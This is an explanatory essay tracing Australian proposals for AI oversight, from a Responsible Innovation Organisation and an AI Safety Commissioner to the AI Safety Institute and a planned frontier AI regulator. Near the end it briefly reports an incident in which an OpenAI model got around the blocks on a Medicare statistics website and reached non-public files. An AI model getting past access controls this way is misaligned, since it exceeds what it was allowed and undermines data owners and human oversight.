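Lindsay and colleagues opposed joint funding by government and industry. They thought the costs would be modest enough for public funding to cover, and that industry money would create very serious risks of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. They proposed a standalone organisation with one full-time commissioner, several part-time ones and a limited lifespan, which would report to Parliament every year.

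Walter and colleagues also preferred government funding but would have accepted contributions from universities and industry groups. They ruled out money from any body that the organisation would regulate or whose interests its decisions would significantly affect. That rule is hard to apply to AI industry groups, because their members are the companies the organisation would be assessing. Walter and colleagues also suggested that the organisation could sell guidance on obtaining its own certificate, but it would then lose a paying customer whenever a company decided the certificate was too hard to get.

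Lindsay and colleagues expected a modest financial commitment because they had in mind an organisation that would contribute to standards, which takes a few experts and some travel. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wanted a high commitment to support public consultation as an essential part of the organisation's policy-making, advice tailored to each industry, and liaison officers inside other expert bodies so that nobody repeated work already done.

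Public funding protects an organisation from pressure by industry but not by ministers, as the UK centre's later history shows. The Centre for Policy Futures did not say how the new body should be funded, but it proposed a way to keep it independent. An Act would establish the organisation, which would report to Parliament instead of a minister. It would advise any member of Parliament who asked and publish all of that advice, so a minister could not suppress an awkward finding.

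The organisation's staffing plan is less reassuring. The Centre admired the United States Digital Service for bringing in technologists for six months to two years at a time. They know how current systems work, which a permanent public servant may not. But many would expect to return to the technology industry soon afterwards, and may hesitate to embarrass a likely future employer. This could affect the organisation's judgment even if nobody paid it anything. Longer appointments, or a waiting period before staff could join a company they had assessed, would reduce the risk but make recruitment harder.

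Public consultation could have given the organisation a source of information besides industry. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute valued it because people with first-hand experience often suggest more practical solutions, and because the public is more likely to trust rules it has helped to shape. Walter and colleagues proposed a rotating panel of members of the public to advise the leadership. The usefulness of either method would have depended on who took part. An open call for comments would probably have attracted much the same respondents as the white paper did, so the organisation would have had to seek out welfare recipients and people who had been refused loans.

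## How the idea became the AI Safety Commissioner, and what followed

In December 2019, nine months after the consultation closed, the Commission dropped the name Responsible Innovation Organisation and proposed an AI Safety Commissioner instead. The proposal was one of 29 in its Discussion Paper, which ran to 232 pages according to Global Government Forum's *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019). The others ranged from more captions on television to a temporary ban on some uses of facial recognition, which the Commission highlighted in *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019).

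### Proposal 19

The Commission set out Proposal 19 in the *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form*, which it gave to respondents. The government would create the Commissioner as "an independent statutory office", meaning one that an Act of Parliament establishes and protects. The office would take a national leadership role on AI, focusing on preventing harm and protecting human rights. It would build the skills of existing regulators, monitor the use of AI and supply policy expertise. It would also draw on diverse expertise, choose its own priorities and get all or most of its funding from the government.

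This settled several matters that Davis and colleagues had left open, including funding and independence. It did not include fines, complaints or help for companies adopting AI. The wording does not explain the new name, but the name fits the narrower purpose and does not suggest the industry role that Lindsay and colleagues had objected to.

Much of what the white paper proposed as powers reappeared elsewhere in the Discussion Paper. Responsible innovation became an aim of a proposed national strategy. A taskforce would consider a voluntary or enforceable certification scheme. A new or existing body would oversee a review of the government's own use of AI. The Commission replaced the idea of a complaints body with proposed changes to the law, such as a presumption that whoever deploys an AI system is liable for its use.

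These changes would have given the nurse in the earlier loan example some help. The bank would probably have had to tell her that AI played a material part in its decision, but she could have demanded an explanation only if she would have been entitled to one from a human lender.

The "blueprint for action" that Davis and colleagues had suggested does not seem to have appeared as a separate document. The closest equivalent is the Final Report's chapter on the AI Safety Commissioner, in which the Australian Human Rights Commission used submissions on the white paper to support the new office. For example, it cited the small firm Remi AI's view that such a body could contribute to long-term policy. It also cited the white paper as evidence that the Forum, among other major international bodies, had seen a need for governments to be better informed about AI. The Commission had co-written the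 white paper, so this was not independent support.

### Recommendations 22 and 23

The Final Report carries the date March 2021 and reached Parliament in May. It contained 38 recommendations, as Sadler reported in *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner*. Recommendation 22 was that the government should establish the Commissioner as an independent statutory office to promote safety and protect human rights in the development and use of AI. The office should:

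- work with regulators to build their technical capacity in the areas they already cover
- monitor and investigate developments and trends in AI, especially where the risk to human rights is high
- provide policy makers with independent expertise on AI and human rights
- issue guidance to government and business on complying with laws and ethical requirements.

Under Recommendation 23, the office should be independent of government in its structure, operations and legislative mandate, although it could sit inside an existing body. It should have adequate resources, wholly or mainly from the government. It should be required to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people, and it should draw on diverse expertise, partly through an AI advisory council.

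The guidance role and the duty towards vulnerable people were additions to Proposal 19. The "national leadership role" and the freedom to choose priorities were dropped. Losing that freedom could have mattered, since a minister who picks an office's projects can keep it away from awkward ones. However, the requirement for independent operations would probably have protected the office's choice of priorities.

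| | Responsible Innovation Organisation (January 2019) | AI Safety Commissioner (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead on responsible innovation, possibly including faster adoption of AI | Promote safety and protect human rights |
| Coercive powers | Possibly demand documents, write binding rules and impose fines | Investigate or audit AI in some circumstances, with no fines proposed |
| Complaints | Possibly decide them and order remedies | No role proposed |
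| Guidance | One possible function among eight | A core function, for government and business |
| Funding | Open, with joint government and industry funding as one option | Wholly or mainly from the government |
| Structure | New or existing body, with its legal form left open | Independent statutory office, separate or within an existing body |

The Commission suggested that the Commissioner could audit every current or planned use of AI-informed decision making by government agencies, review the rules on government purchasing, and write guidance on how to give reasons for a decision made with AI. Such an audit might have caught a scheme such as robodebt, depending on how "AI-informed" was defined. The Discussion Paper counted a decision as AI-informed only if AI had "materially assisted" in making it, and robodebt used simple averaging. The Allens Hub's *Submission* on the Discussion Paper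 recommended defining the scope clearly.

The Commission took no position on where the office should sit, and described two Australian models. The eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harm, began as a standalone office under a 2015 Act, but the media regulator employs the Commissioner's staff. The National Children's Commissioner works inside the Human Rights Commission itself. The Commission suggested that the Attorney-General's Department run a public consultation before anyone decided, which was sensible because the Commission was a possible host.

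The Commission allowed for some funding from industry or the community, with protections against conflicts of interest. Responsible Technology Australia, an advocacy group, had suggested an industry levy. A levy has an advantage over the voluntary contributions that worried earlier respondents, because a company unhappy with an audit could not stop paying it.

The suggested advisory council is harder to reconcile with the call for diverse perspectives. The Commission's list of possible members included the ACCC, the privacy and eSafety regulators, the Chief Scientist, CSIRO and the national statistician, all of them public bodies or officials. Davis and colleagues had wanted the people most exposed to new technology to help govern the organisation. The Commission hoped the office would hear from groups that policy makers rarely consult, but it did not suggest council seats for them.

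### Leaving innovation to others

The Commission's first main decision was that the office should have no direct role in promoting the economic benefits of innovation. The Commission argued that many companies already have a commercial interest in promoting AI, while far fewer bodies concentrate on safety and human rights. It also argued that protecting human rights is more likely to foster responsible innovation than to stifle it, because a stable regulatory environment encourages investment.

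The argument about who else is doing the work is stronger than the argument about investment. It holds even if safety rules cost companies money, and it avoids the conflict between promotion and enforcement. The investment argument has the same weakness as the white paper's business case. It is plausible, but the Commission did not compare investment under stronger and weaker protections.

Respondents were less divided than it might seem. UTS and the consultancy KPMG both wanted the office to focus on human rights, but neither thought it unusual for one public body to promote innovation as well. The Commonwealth Bank also supported the human rights focus. No bank had responded to the white paper by name, so the Commonwealth Bank's support was at least some evidence that a large lender could accept the narrower purpose.

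The decision weakened the business case, which the white paper had based on faster adoption of AI. The new office would have to persuade a government mainly by preventing harm, and it is hard to show a finance minister how much harm has been prevented.

### Helping regulators instead of becoming one

The second decision was that the Commissioner should support existing regulators and not become the regulator of AI. The Commission reasoned that AI is a cluster of technologies with almost limitless uses, only some of which affect human rights, so regulating particular uses would work better than regulating the technology. Its example was bank lending. Banks have always assessed whether people can repay, and AI changes only the method, so the financial regulator needs to understand the new method and apply the law it already knows.

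The OAIC, which had opposed a second privacy enforcer in 2019, told the Commission that regulators needed technical expertise and again recommended the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a model. The Digital Industry Group made a similar point to the Commission's about context, arguing that most problems came from how people applied AI in a particular sector. The Commission reported "general agreement" that no single body should regulate every use of AI, but cited only three submissions, from the Commonwealth Bank, the digital rights group Access Now and an individual.

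The reasoning is convincing for lending, where a new AI regulator would have to learn banking and would then duplicate an existing regulator's work. But training can't give a regulator authority it lacks. An expert in the Commissioner's office could have shown the financial regulator how private schooling affected the nurse's score, but schooling would still not have been a protected characteristic. The Commission also wanted changes to the law, but it recommended them separately, so a government could have created the office without closing the gaps in the law.

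Some respondents wanted the office to have stronger powers. The NSW Bar Association suggested that it should possibly have enforcement powers. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted it to audit systems for bias and have the authority to ban them or issue fines. The Digital Industry Group, however, warned that examining algorithms in detail could expose sensitive commercial information, and that companies might then invest less in Australia.

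The Commission took a middle position, recommending that the office have the power to investigate or audit AI, including algorithms, in some circumstances. It expected the office to use this power sparingly. This was a reasonable answer to the industry's concern, because an auditor can inspect an algorithm without publishing it. The power also addressed the weakness in the Centre for Policy Futures' earlier plan, which had relied on companies to cooperate.

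However, this power is described in the chapter's discussion and is barely present in Recommendation 22, which refers to investigating "developments and trends". A government could have accepted the recommendation as written and created an office that published reports on trends but could not make a bank open its model. Even with the full power, the office would have had to pass its findings to another body whenever a company refused to change.

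### The years without a Commissioner

Two years after the Final Report, the office did not exist. By March 2023 the Commission was campaigning for a national Human Rights Act, partly to protect people from biased AI in public decisions, as Biometric Update reported in *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*. Such an Act would have supplied some of the legal backing that an AI office needs.

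The Commission also kept returning to its earlier work. In a July 2023 submission, it described the Final Report as the culmination of a three-year national investigation (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2023). In May 2024 it made another submission, *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), to a Senate inquiry. By September 2024 the government was consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and the Commission welcomed its plan to make human rights a key factor in deciding which uses were high-risk.

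In its 2025 National AI Plan, the government then moved away from mandatory guardrails and towards reliance on existing law, as the Australian Human Rights Commission noted in its 2026 fact sheet *Technology*. Five years after the Final Report, the Commission still listed a commissioner among the measures it wanted, but called the role "AI Commissioner" rather than "AI Safety Commissioner".

A related recommendation in the Final Report, a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, did become law. The Australian Law Reform Commission and the ACCC had also recommended it, so its passage is weak evidence of the Final Report's influence.

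### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Keep Australians safe*) said the institute would deal with both "upstream" risks, which lie in what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people once a system is in use. Existing regulators would remain responsible for harms in their own fields and report any gaps in the law to the institute.

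That division of labour closely resembles the one in Recommendation 22. Australia's AI Safety Institute says its goals are to test new models, support regulators and agencies, and shape safe development and international governance. It monitors AI's real effects in Australia and has its own technical specialists. By July 2026 it had begun testing frontier (the most advanced) systems and had finished a project on the risks of AI agents acting together, as Rowland, Wells and colleagues reported in *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

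The institute's legal status is quite different, because it is part of the industry department and cites no Act that gives it powers or protects its independence. The department handled its creation as an internal matter. In *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a ministerial submission the department later released, officials asked Tim Ayres, the minister for both industry and science, to "note" their approach by 8 December 2025. The department promises the institute will give regulators "independent advice", but that independence depends on the minister and officials above the institute. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had the same weakness.

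The institute also claims no power to audit. It works with leading AI companies under memorandums of understanding, which a company can decline to sign. That may be enough for testing a new model from a developer that wants the government's goodwill, but it is of little use against a lender or agency that does not want to be examined. The separate National AI Centre is mainly responsible for business guidance, which would have been a core job of the Commissioner.

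Human rights are also less prominent. The institute helps agencies ensure that Australian laws, including those on discrimination and privacy, continue to protect people from AI. But human rights are not among its three goals, and it has no stated duty like the one in Recommendation 23 to consider marginalised people. It focuses more on frontier models, which barely featured in the 2019 debates.

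The available record suggests that the government took the idea for the institute from other countries rather than from the Commission, despite the institute's resemblance to the body the Commission proposed. The institute refers to the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement between governments to advance AI safety. HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) described it as mirroring efforts by other signatories, and Information Age, in *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, said Australia was following the European Union, the United States, Britain and others. The Commission wrote only that the institute "may to some extent" implement its proposal. That seems about right for technical support and monitoring, but it seems to overstate how far the institute meets the proposal on independence and investigative powers.

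### A regulator for frontier AI

The government changed its approach again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department and promised legislated Australian Standards for AI. Information Age called this a significant change of policy in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The standards, as Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described them in *AI in Australia's interests*, were largely about data centres, which would, for example, have to pay for their own power supply. In *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*, Human Rights Commissioner Finlay (2026) welcomed the announcement but said it lacked an important element, and asked for human rights to be an express part of the agenda. She did not ask for an AI Safety Commissioner.

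Days later, Rowland and colleagues announced that the government would develop a framework to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies. The term "automated decision-making" could cover another scheme like robodebt whether or not its software counted as AI. The Attorney-General would lead the work, so it did not depend on a new office.

Others still wanted a regulator. In June, Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) had proposed an independent one, called the Australian AI Safety Commission, in a submission to a Senate inquiry. A much stronger argument for a regulator came from an incident on 18 June, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached files that were not public. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Ministers said the model had obtained no personal details and that the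 data had since become public.

Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates a parliamentary committee on AI to 20 August. The committee wrote to Albanese in October. It recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. The Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) described it as a response to the breach. The regulator would be able to impose financial penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute.

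EconoTimes, in *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), listed what frontier companies would have to do:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

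This is close to what the Commission advised against in 2021, a dedicated regulator with rules for a technology instead of its uses. That advice doesn't cover every case, as the June breach shows. The model was not deciding anyone's loan or benefit, so existing regulators had no familiar activity to supervise, and the Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The Commission's argument remains sound for AI that helps to make decisions, which is what it was writing about.

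The proposed regulator would also do little about that older problem, because its duties would fall on the developers of the most advanced models. A bank with an ordinary statistical loan model would not be covered, and the nurse would still depend on existing regulators and whatever technical help the institute gave them.

The parliamentary committee's final report, published in November, contained more than 40 recommendations, including the proposed regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of this was yet law. When the government announced the regulator, it said it would consult further and gave no date for a bill.
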